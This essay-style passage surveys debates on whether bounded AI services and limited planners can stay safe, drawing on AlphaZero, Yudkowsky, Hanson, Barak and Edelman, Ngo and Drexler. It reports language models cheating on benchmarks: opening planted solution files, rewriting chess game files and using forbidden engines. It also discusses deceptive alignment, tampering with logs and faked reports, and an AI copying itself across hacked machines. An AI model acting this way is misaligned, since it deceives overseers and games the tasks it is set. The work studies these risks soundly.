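Mathematics does not seem to be what keeps AlphaProof in bounds. One part of CheatBench required agents with computer access to work independently on unsolved problems, but planted a file that supposedly contained a solution. The agents tried to access the file in 52% to 98% of episodes, depending on the model. Opus 5.5, the most honest model overall, did so in 62%. AlphaProof has no such file to open. Some newer provers are closer to these agents. Seed-Prover 1.5, for instance, learned to call software tools during training.

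### What made the difference?

The language models in these tests differ from AlphaZero in what they know, how developers trained them and what they can do, so Palisade's results can't show that the command line alone was responsible for the tampering. Connecting AlphaZero to a command line would probably achieve nothing, since its network has never learned what a file is. But o1-preview could not tamper with the game without the command line, whatever it knew.

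Much older programs show that a system can game its task without knowing about the wider world. Rogero recalls a program that drove a boat in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing a race, and a simulated body that slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in its simulator. Both found their tricks more or less by accident, and training reinforced them. AlphaZero also learned by trial and error, but chess has no such bug, which probably partly explains its good behaviour.

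Of these differences, researchers have best isolated the effect of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of an original model and a version of it that had received reinforcement learning for reasoning. The version with this training gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1, the model that Palisade had caught tampering. Both models in a pair faced the same tasks with the same possible actions. The comparison is imperfect because some of the original models were too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

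More deliberation at the time of the task had a smaller and less regular effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it. This would be surprising if cheating simply came from planning, as better moves in Go come from more search.

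The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often the model cheats. Phan and colleagues replaced the developers' own software with a general-purpose alternative, leaving the networks unchanged. Averaged over nine categories, the cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42% to 97%. Kimi K3's rate at board games fell from 31% to 14%.

Someone who shares Drexler's hopes for limited services can find support in these numbers. Palisade's models needed an open command line, a vague request and unprotected files to cheat, and engineers can deal with each of those. AlphaProof does advanced mathematics without any of them. Training can also reduce cheating. Under the developer's own software, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 49% of cases on average, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in about 11% on much the same tasks. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a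 model did not take the opportunities they planted.

The important fact for Yudkowsky's side is that nobody trained these models to tamper with chess games. The behaviour appeared once the models combined general knowledge, training on hard problems and access to a computer, much as in his story about the enlarged MuZero. Protecting files prevents tampering only with the files somebody thought to protect, and a more useful agent would need access to many more files.

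These tests also leave a gap in MIRI's argument about extinction, which requires a goal that lasts beyond the current task. The agents mostly sought a better result on the task they were given, and nothing suggests that o1-preview pursued any chess goal after the game was over. A test that ends when the result is scored cannot show whether an agent has a longer-lasting goal.

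## Does superhuman planning carry over from games to the open world?

The language models that tampered with chess games could act outside the game, but they were mediocre planners. Nobody has shown a system that is as far above human level at planning in business or politics as AlphaZero is in chess. Yudkowsky assumes in his warning about the open world that someone eventually will, but some optimists doubt that anyone will. They accept that games are closed and conclude from this that superhuman planning will matter much less outside them.

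Their argument is mostly about whether AI can plan better than humans in an open world. Whether AI would be dangerous is a separate question, since a system might do enormous damage with plans no better than a person's.

### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought an AI's basic design, or architecture, mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised parts built by many companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans seem to have a better brain design than chimpanzees, and that this mattered a lot. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain that let people pass on knowledge through culture.

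In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program was simpler than its predecessors and played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory had built it. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and no AI had needed to improve its own design.

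Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But human players also had all the information they needed, and they took centuries to learn less than the program learned in three days. He thought anyone who still expected slow progress would have to assume that the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks, and that AI could not quickly learn them from people. He wanted that assumption written down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

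Hanson answered that the real issue was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as the whole economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software still combines such tools in complicated ways, and its makers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. Hanson therefore doubted that finding one more tool, even the last one needed, would let a team get far ahead of everyone else. He admitted that neither view was easy to disprove.

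Hanson was right that success in one closed game is weak evidence about tasks as broad as the economy. But his comparison with sorting understates AlphaGo Zero's significance, because DeepMind's method replaced a complicated combination of parts with a simpler one and soon worked for chess and shogi too. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would count strongly against that view.

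Language models have since supplied part of that record. Developers use much the same kind of network for translation, programming and conversation, and have improved its performance greatly by making it larger. Yudkowsky later said he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity this took. He added that this made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

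Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Several companies also sell models of similar ability, so no laboratory has a lead like DeepMind's in Go. Yudkowsky seems to have been more accurate about design, and Hanson about the value of knowledge and the number of competitors.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

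People studied Go for centuries and were still a long way from the best possible play. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists then at Harvard, argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that long-term strategy in the real world leaves much less room for improvement. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They also accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that plans over years, but they doubted that it would have much of an advantage over people who used other AI systems.

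Much of their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. They say an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of what it has done is that it was trying to achieve that goal. The goal is long-term if it takes planning on a scale comparable to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

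"Short-term AI" is therefore a much wider category than Karnofsky's tools, and includes systems that drive cars or trade shares. AlphaZero also belongs in it because, although it may give up a queen for an advantage many moves later, the game soon ends and the rules determine the result.

Barak and Edelman then compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. An AI adviser has to explain how each decision would improve something the executive can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive could pursue a strategy whose only justification was a vast tree of moves and countermoves, and the board would have to trust it blindly. In 2012, Yudkowsky had cited chess programs, whose moves are justified in the same way, to argue that people could not check an AI's advice. Barak and Edelman use this to argue that sensible boards would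 not follow such advice, and that such strategies would rarely be worth following in a world as unpredictable as ours.

On this view, people would lose control only if somebody built powerful AI with long-term goals and such systems were so much better in several key areas that anyone using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

### The argument from chaos

Barak and Edelman's main reason for doubting this is that many real systems are chaotic, or behave as if they were. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially into large errors about the future. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is $\delta_0$, the error doubles every $d$ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$. The forecast then lasts for

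$$T = d \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

days. If the error doubles every two days, a forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more precise gets only about 20 more days of useful forecasts. Another thousandfold improvement buys another 20. Beyond that point a simple rule, such as expecting average weather for the season, does as well as the most sophisticated model. Barak and Edelman think economies and politics work in a similar way, though they do not claim that these meet the formal definition of chaos.

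AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could play it no better than we do. Chess leaves a lot of room to play better than humans do. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, so a machine could do better only by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. AlphaZero shows how much room there is in chess, but that tells us little about how much of business or war is like chess rather than pinball.

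Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. They consider politicians and chief executives to be the people who make the longest-term decisions.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
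| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

This is weak evidence about AI. Leaders also need charm, experience and luck, and selecting for those leaves less room to select for test scores. In the table, chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores, which hints at the opposite conclusion. Most importantly, the scores cover only the human range, so they cannot show what a mind far outside it could do.

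The argument from chaos is better, but critics found gaps in it. One LessWrong commenter objected that chaos theory's usual results apply to systems that stay within fixed limits and settle into a stable pattern. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling, which leaves room for a planner to guide their growth better than people do. Barak replied that one can split such a process into a predictable trend and a chaotic part that is just noise in the long run, and that a simple rule captures the trend about as well as a complicated one. That works for forecasting, but someone trying to change the trend needs to know which inventions to pursue and which resources to gain, and the simple rule does not provide that.

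Planners can also cope with unpredictability by correcting their plans as they go. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, even though it is chaotic, but would have to adjust what they do daily. AlphaZero also adjusts, searching again after each reply instead of committing to a line of fifty moves. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plot in which an AI changes one person's tone of voice to set off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, but much less of an obstacle to a planner that watches what happens and responds. Barak and Edelman could fairly answer that responding well is a short-term skill, and that their human executive would have AI help with it too.

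AI Impacts concludes that each additional bit of intelligence brings less benefit in a chaotic setting, but that finding good rules of thumb remains difficult and intelligence still helps. On this account, an AI's advantage would be smaller in long-term strategy than in chess, but there is no reason to think it would be close to zero. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence. A reader of Barak's blog argued that even if most elaborate strategies fail, an AI needs to find only one that works.

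### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman have another argument that does not depend on chaos, which is that training over long periods is hard. Suppose a system gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^H.$$

If 1% of steps lead to a dead end, about 37% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the reward. With 1,000 steps, about one attempt in 23,000 does. AlphaZero largely avoids this problem, in their view, because chess allows few moves in each position and the program can go back to a position and try something else, whereas a company can't go back and undo the decisions that bankrupted it. Self-play also helps, because even two equally weak players finish their game, and the program can learn from the result.

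They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, and they do not expect long-term goals to emerge unless they help with those tasks. Their example is GPT-3, which learned to predict the next fragment of text. If it had been maximising its success over a whole passage, it could have written "blah" about ten times, accepting low scores for those, so that each further "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

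A commenter on LessWrong accepted in a long reply that many of their considerations reduce the risk, but described two ways in which short-term training might still produce long-term goals. In one, a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for results, such as what users report in the first hour. This rewards good software, but also tampering with logs or faking user reports. Months later the company discovers some of the tampering and trains against it. The training now favours systems that don't tamper, but equally those that tamper only in ways nobody will discover later. The second kind has to care about what happens long after its task ends. The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

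The other possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI already has some long-term goal and performs well in training so that the training will not change it. Almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to do this, so good performance would not reveal which goal it had. The commenter estimated about a 25% chance that this would soon become a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve.

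Edelman replied that deceptive alignment would have to happen extremely consistently to refute his and Barak's view, because otherwise people could use the systems without it. He also thought companies would notice tampering and try to stop it, as they do with dishonest employees, because it would cost them money. The commenter doubted that developers could tell deceptive systems from the others. Another participant compared the problem to climate change, in which those who cause the harm suffer little of it.

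Edelman and Barak had also suggested that engineers might extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system, noting that some components of AlphaZero had inspired improvements to Stockfish. The commenter did not consider this a successful extraction. Edelman, speaking only for himself, agreed that extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard.

The cheating experiments since then fit parts of both accounts. Models rewrote game files and got help from forbidden engines, the sort of tampering the commenter expected. But they mostly did it to succeed at the task they were given, as Barak and Edelman's view of short-term training would suggest. Nobody has shown that training models against tampering gives them a goal that outlasts the task.

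### Forecasting and persuasion

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable prediction. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Like Barak and Edelman, they think human skill at some tasks is already near the limit because so much depends on chance.

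Experiments put some pressure on the second prediction, since chatbots have persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders whom the researchers paid for succeeding.

These experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It concerns trained people, and someone who earns a bonus for persuading others in an experiment may have no training. The prediction is also about getting people to act against their own interests, as when a fraudster talks someone out of their savings, and that may be much harder than winning an argument.

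The experiments also challenge Barak and Edelman's scepticism about AI's powers of manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to part a dog from a bone knows that greater intelligence has diminishing returns in manipulation. Commenters objected that a dog cannot follow an argument, so the example shows only the limits of the listener. However, the experiments tested single conversations with measurable results, the kind of short task at which Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel, so they could be wrong about persuasion and still be right about strategy.

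Forecasting is closer to planning, because a planner has to predict what its actions will lead to. In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting competition site, for the first time. That counts against the idea that people hold a lasting advantage in forecasting. A single win is limited evidence, though, because luck affects any one season, and finishing ahead of individual entrants is easier than beating a good team's combined forecast. Forecasts scored within a season are also little evidence of how well AI can predict events ten years away, where Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest.

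Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises people to concentrate on questions that are neither so easy that a rule of thumb is enough nor so hard that the outcome depends on chance. Barak and Edelman cite this advice in support of their view, but it doesn't establish how wide the useful middle range is for a machine. AI could widen that range by reading more and combining more evidence than a human team can, even if no intelligence could forecast the questions beyond it.

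Persuasion and forecasting do not require planning in AlphaZero's sense, because neither requires comparing long sequences of one's own actions. But an open-world planner would need both skills, and these results are some evidence that people have not reached the limit of either.

### Danger without superhuman strategy

One commenter pointed out that if Barak and Edelman are right that no AI will ever be much better at long-term strategy than a well-advised person, a dangerous AI would choose short plans that used its other skills. It could break into computer networks and copy itself onto as many machines as possible, which takes hacking ability more than foresight. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking. They also observe that Stalin and Kim Jong-un have controlled nuclear weapons, and neither needed superhuman foresight to be dangerous.

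Barak and Edelman answer that defenders will have the same skills. Barak expected attackers and defenders to keep finding and fixing security flaws much as they do now, with AI on both sides. He and Edelman recommend more research on prevention, which also protects against human criminals, and they hope AI will help people write software with mathematical proof that it is secure. Their answer is weakest in assuming that the defending AI is on our side. If AI becomes superhuman at short tasks, people will depend on it to contain other AI, and the defending systems might join the attackers if they have the same faults. A security proof also covers only what its writers modelled, so it gives no protection against a flaw in hardware they assumed would work.

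Narayanan and Kapoor's case likewise rests on more than forecasting and persuasion. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasts of rapid AI progress, disputes six of their theses. One is that people can sufficiently reduce the risk by controlling AI, without also giving it the right goals. Another is that advanced AI will spread slowly, perhaps over decades, because people will be too worried about safety to adopt it quickly. Either thesis could be true even if AI became better than people at forecasting, so most of their argument about danger does not depend on which of the two forecasts better.

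Conversely, superhuman planning in the open world need not be dangerous. A program that reschedules trains after a storm has to deal with weather, breakdowns and passengers, but the plans it compares consist of train movements. It could become as superior to human dispatchers as AlphaZero is to grandmasters without planning to interfere with its operators, as long as its options are limited to changing the timetable.

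In a long reply on LessWrong, one commenter agreed that AI systems probably won't take over the world, which is close to what Barak and Edelman argue. But the commenter still put the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20%, and thought this made it the largest single existential risk to humanity.

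## Can bounded services do the work people want from advanced AI?

A program that can only change a train timetable might plan better than any human dispatcher and still be safe. But Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) requires confined systems to do nearly every job that people want from advanced AI, including building new AI. If some valuable jobs require an unconfined planner, somebody will probably build one, however well the confined systems behave.

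### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) compared services with what he called an AGI agent, a single, generally intelligent system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. He thought such agents would offer "no compelling value". People want AI to drive a car, prove a theorem or design a spacecraft, and none of these services needs all the abilities of the others. Developers do need a general way to produce new services, but Drexler expected AI to automate that too, through many separate tools for designing, training and testing systems. Once those tools could produce a system for any task, customers would have little reason to pay for a riskier agent that had every ability at once.

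Drexler also thought separate components would be easier to control. Engineers can test a component by itself, limit the information it receives, and have rival systems criticise its work. They can also limit a system's goals in time and resources, so that seizing power would gain it nothing. But he thought people would probably still build AGI agents unless someone actively stopped it, because services that can build anything can build agents too. He hoped that by then people would have advanced services to help them manage the danger.

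Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design, which seems to require an agent because it involves understanding what people want, searching for plans and explaining them. He divided the job into stages. One component talks with the client and produces an informal description of what to build, and another turns this into a technical specification. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again. People and other AI systems compare the results before anyone builds anything. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

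Like AlphaZero, the third component searches through options and tests them in a simulator. But AlphaZero's simulator is exact, while an engineer's always leaves something out, as in Bostrom's example of the evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio. Drexler relied partly on efficiency to keep components on task, since developers who select for performance will select against effort wasted on anything else. This selection should remove idle distractions, but it favours any trick that raises the component's score.

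Drexler expected people to give AI control of tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where speed matters most. He thought they would keep strategic decisions for themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop but provides for an immediate counterstrike, so people can choose a strategy slowly and still act on it quickly. He expected senior leaders to keep their authority unless more powerful people stopped trusting them and removed them.

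That exception matters in business, where shareholders can replace a chief executive whose choices are repeatedly worse than the AI's first suggestion. Drexler also allowed that a leader short of time might scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". Such a leader may have little more control than Aja Huang had when he placed AlphaGo's stones.

The rest of Drexler's case concerns how broad abilities are organised. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers who train separately and mostly work separately, because each needs little of what the others know. Drexler expected AI to follow the same pattern. He was struck by a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts started out alike and specialised during training, though nobody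 had assigned them roles.

This is good evidence that specialisation helps, but weaker evidence for bounded services. The experts were parts of a single system, and no person chose how they divided the work. An inspector could not easily say what job any of them had, whereas Drexler's hopes for testing and oversight depend on divisions that people can understand.

### Ngo and McCluskey on the cost of dividing work

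Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler several times in 2018 and 2019. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that resists division was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from reading and conversation, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He could not see how a service that understood ideas would hand such an impression to a service that wrote essays. He accepted AI with internal modules but objected to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them, because networks trained as a whole were already outperforming systems with hand-designed parts. AlphaGo Zero, which was simpler and stronger than its predecessors, fits his argument.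 Ngo added that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need those abilities too, it may be more efficient to combine the services in one system that learns new tasks quickly.

The other half of the dilemma concerns whatever combines the services. Ngo imagined an overseer that assigns services to each new task and follows through on complicated plans. It would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning, and probably training over very long periods. He accepted that many services could be confined but was much less sure that the overseer could be. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and that they would then disagree again about how much this would reduce performance.

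He also expected companies to remove people from the process, much as Branwen had predicted tool users would. If a chief executive cannot improve on the AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and its owners may tell the AI to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

The two men agreed on much else. Ngo was sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything. He also thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely than an agent to cause an existential catastrophe, so he wanted most safety researchers to study agents. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths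 removes only 4.5. He was less confident of this than of his other claims.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, was more hopeful. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (McCluskey, 2019) he noted that Drexler had made a similar proposal about nanotechnology. Drexler first described self-copying machines, and later recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself. CAIS likewise keeps recursive improvement of AI but has no system improve itself. McCluskey thought nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer the factories because they were safer and had few drawbacks. He found the incentives in AI harder to predict.

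McCluskey considered what would happen if someone wanted a cure for cancer. In his scenario, people would use a lot of help from AI to divide the job into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. He guessed that this might delay the cure by hours to months compared with an agent that worked alone. He expected most people to accept such a delay, but found the example close enough to a real temptation to be "unsettling". He thought one of the weakest parts of Drexler's case was the assumption that responsible organisations would develop CAIS well before anyone else could build equally powerful AI.

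McCluskey also proposed a way to tell whether CAIS was failing. If developers had to give their systems broad, open-ended goals to compete, that would be a "fire alarm" for AI experts. He was about 50% confident that CAIS and normal vigilance by developers would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky on AI that does alignment research

Alignment research, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend, would be the most important service if AI is dangerous. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that fairly narrow systems might do it better than people. Shah, corresponding with Yudkowsky about the debate, summarised Yudkowsky's answer as plausible but unlikely, because AI that relied on shallow rules of thumb would "probably not scale" to doing such research better than humans.

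Yudkowsky rejected the summary's word "plausible" as too weak. He said that such AI is dangerous because the work itself is powerful, whatever method the AI uses, and that asking for a safely weak system to do it was like asking for "nonwet water". Shah reworded the claim to say that any AI that helped enough to make a real difference was almost certainly already dangerous. He also reminded Yudkowsky of an earlier remark that a narrow system of this kind was among the more plausible miracles one could hope for.

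Yudkowsky complained that people switch between different meanings of "AI that helps with alignment". One is AI that helps with literature reviews, which he thought was safe but far too weak. Another is AI clever enough to hand over a textbook from the future, which he thought would be powerful enough but deadly. A third is AI that researchers use to translate the inside of a neural network into human language, which he doubted would be enough. Shah said he meant the third.

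Yudkowsky argued that literature reviews were a weak example of what bounded AI could offer, because if they could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on having humans write them. This is a good test for work that money can buy, but it is less useful for work that depends on scarce skill, such as designing experiments on neural networks. For that work, a large supply of moderately good AI researchers might provide something that $50 million could not.

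His claim about the power of the work also needs the qualification he gave Ngo, that the danger depends on how much of reality a system must understand. He had accepted that a theorem prover could be superhuman and still fairly safe. Alignment research would fit his description of "nonwet water" only if it cannot be divided into parts that each need a limited understanding of the world, and he did not show that it can't. Shah's assistants were an attempt to divide it this way.

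### A drug programme divided into services

Medical research makes a useful test because both sides have used it. Soares once warned that an AI told to cure cancer without harming the patient might still steal resources, fill the world with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answered that medical research consists of many different jobs, and that law and institutional rules already require human oversight of several of them. He therefore counted oversight as part of the task. A programme to develop one drug might divide like this:

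| Service | What it produces | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A ranked list of proteins for a drug to act on | Laboratory experiments |
| Designing molecules | Candidate compounds | Simulations, then tests on cells and animals |
| Designing the trial | Doses, criteria for patients, a measure of success | Regulators and an ethics committee |
| Running the trial | Recruitment, monitoring and data | Doctors and independent monitors |
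| Managing the programme | Budgets, and advice to continue or stop | The company's executives |

The first two services suit Drexler's model well. A laboratory can test what each produces. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a molecule will work, the molecule will fail in a dish of cells, and only some chemistry work will be wasted. Neither service needs much information about the people who use it.

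A service that runs the trial is harder to confine, because it deals with patients and doctors for years. If the company rewards it for a favourable result, it could discourage sicker patients from enrolling or record a side effect as unrelated to the drug. The sales assistant that could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale had the same kind of opportunity. The company could instead reward accurate data and have a separate system with no stake in the result look for irregularities. Drexler expected services to make this sort of check easy.

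Ngo's point about division would apply when something unexpected happened. Suppose two patients develop liver problems because the drug also acts on a second protein. That discovery affects the choice of molecule, the dose and which patients to recruit, so it has to reach several services. A manager who sees only summaries may miss it, and a single model that had read everything might notice it sooner. The company could let one general model see all the records but allow it only to write memos, which would keep much of the benefit of using a single model. The memos would still influence people, as Yudkowsky pointed out about tools, but the company could check them against the records.

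Human approval need not slow drug development much. Suppose 100 decisions require approval and each approval takes two working days. If none overlap, approval adds 200 working days, most of a working year. If people approve only the 20 decisions that affect patients or large sums of money, it adds 40 working days, less than 2% of the ten or so years a drug commonly takes to develop. The pace depends mainly on how long patients' bodies take to respond to treatment. Approval would add proportionally much more time to work that an AI could otherwise finish in an afternoon, such as software development, and companies there will be more tempted to skip it.

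The managing service is a small-scale version of Ngo's overseer. If it proposes next quarter's budget and the executives choose among its options, its task is bounded. If the company instead tells it to maximise profits from all its drugs over 20 years, the same system has a reason to conceal bad results and influence regulators, even though the formal division into services is unchanged.

Even if the programme worked, Yudkowsky could accept its success without changing his mind, since a new drug would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Alignment research is also harder to test than medicine, which helps his side. People can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers before approving it. If researchers propose a way to keep a superhuman AI honest, they can test it on weaker systems, but success there may not carry over. A service that does alignment research is therefore harder to score,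 and the molecule designer depends on scoring to stay useful.

### Drexler's revision after language models

OpenAI published GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Drexler had written in the report that generality in AI was "a challenge, not a default". He found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He also doubted that developers would ever treat all of medical research as one task for a generic system to learn.

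By 2023 he had changed part of this view. He acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that an AGI agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but he now thought that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them.

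Drexler kept his main conclusion but supported it differently. Developers can adapt one general model to many roles through further training or instructions, so generality makes specialized systems easier to produce. Language models had also learned a great deal about the world from text, without acting in it, which reduced his concern about training agents by trial and error in lifelike environments. But a model that can imitate all kinds of people can also imitate one who seeks power. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than an "open agency", his term for many systems with separate roles doing work that people can direct. He expected irresponsible or malicious people to be the main threat.

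The revision is reasonable, but it makes the services model harder to refute. If one general model counts as a different service each time someone gives it a new role, almost any AI product fits the description. For safety, the roles also have to be independent. Two copies of a model that act as proposer and critic may share blind spots, though Drexler thought different training and instructions could make them diverse enough. Good behaviour in one role also does not guarantee good behaviour in another, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven record in CheatBench showed.

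### General models and specialists in 2026

Chess allows a clean comparison between general models and specialists. In 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, opened its Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the chess setup in *Game Arena*. A model receives the position and the previous moves as text. It has no chess engine or other tools, and no list of legal moves. It loses the game if it proposes four illegal moves in a row.

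Each pair of models played 40 games, and the researchers set the lowest rating to zero. Among the models of early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1,325, followed by GPT-5.2 with 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236. The weaker models proposed more illegal moves as their games went on. The order changed in poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money. A customer who wanted the best player would have had to choose a different model for each game, as Drexler's view of specialisation suggests.

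*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 39 models and ten games, including bargaining and a team word game. This time one general model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, led the combined ranking with a rating of 424. GPT-6 Astra was fourth at 313, a gap that means Carbon should score about 65% against it across the ten games. The ratings only place the models relative to one another, so they aren't human ratings and can't be compared with the earlier ones.

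Strong models were expensive to run. Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 28 cents per turn, with each game weighted equally, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model in the ranking, cost 0.13 cents. Only six of the 39 models were the strongest available at their price. Buyers' wide choice of price and strength fits Drexler's expectation that developers would economise on resources, although all six of those models are general.

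The best language model for chess seems to be a specialist. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a language model trained for chess. The researchers tested it in 32 games against eight chess engines of varying strength, which makes the result easier to interpret than one from a contest among language models. QUEEN reached a rating of 2,697 on the scale used by the chess site Lichess, more than 600 points above one leading general model and more than 450 above another. It had gained 915 points over seven rounds of learning from the results of search, much as AlphaZero's network did.

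QUEEN still fell short of Leela, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. The researchers attributed the gap to the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in words. Thirty-two games give only a rough rating, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns against comparing ratings between papers, since no two of the chess papers it surveyed used the same tournament setting. Even so, it is fairly clear that the engine is stronger than the specialised language model, which is far stronger than the general ones.

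This fits Drexler's view, but chess is among the most favourable cases for specialists because it has exact rules and unlimited practice. Office and laboratory jobs are rarely like that, and for them companies have mostly sold general models, given them tools and assigned them longer tasks. The same models that played board games in CheatBench also did creative writing, professional office work and research mathematics. Ngo's remark that people use one set of abilities for many jobs describes this much better than Drexler's original forecast.

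McCluskey's fire alarm has not clearly gone off. Most of these agents work on a task that a user has given them, and companies can compete without selling a system that maximises money without limit. But his alarm covers only the goals that developers choose. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had started from a cyber evaluation, which would ordinarily be called a bounded task.

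A general model can also use a specialist. Drexler predicted this arrangement when he wrote that broadly capable systems would coordinate narrower ones, and CheatBench's board games show both its value and its weakness. The strong engine the models could reach was a bounded service that answered only one kind of question. Those bounds did not stop models from cheating with it, because the model that decided when to use the engine was in the position of Ngo's overseer.
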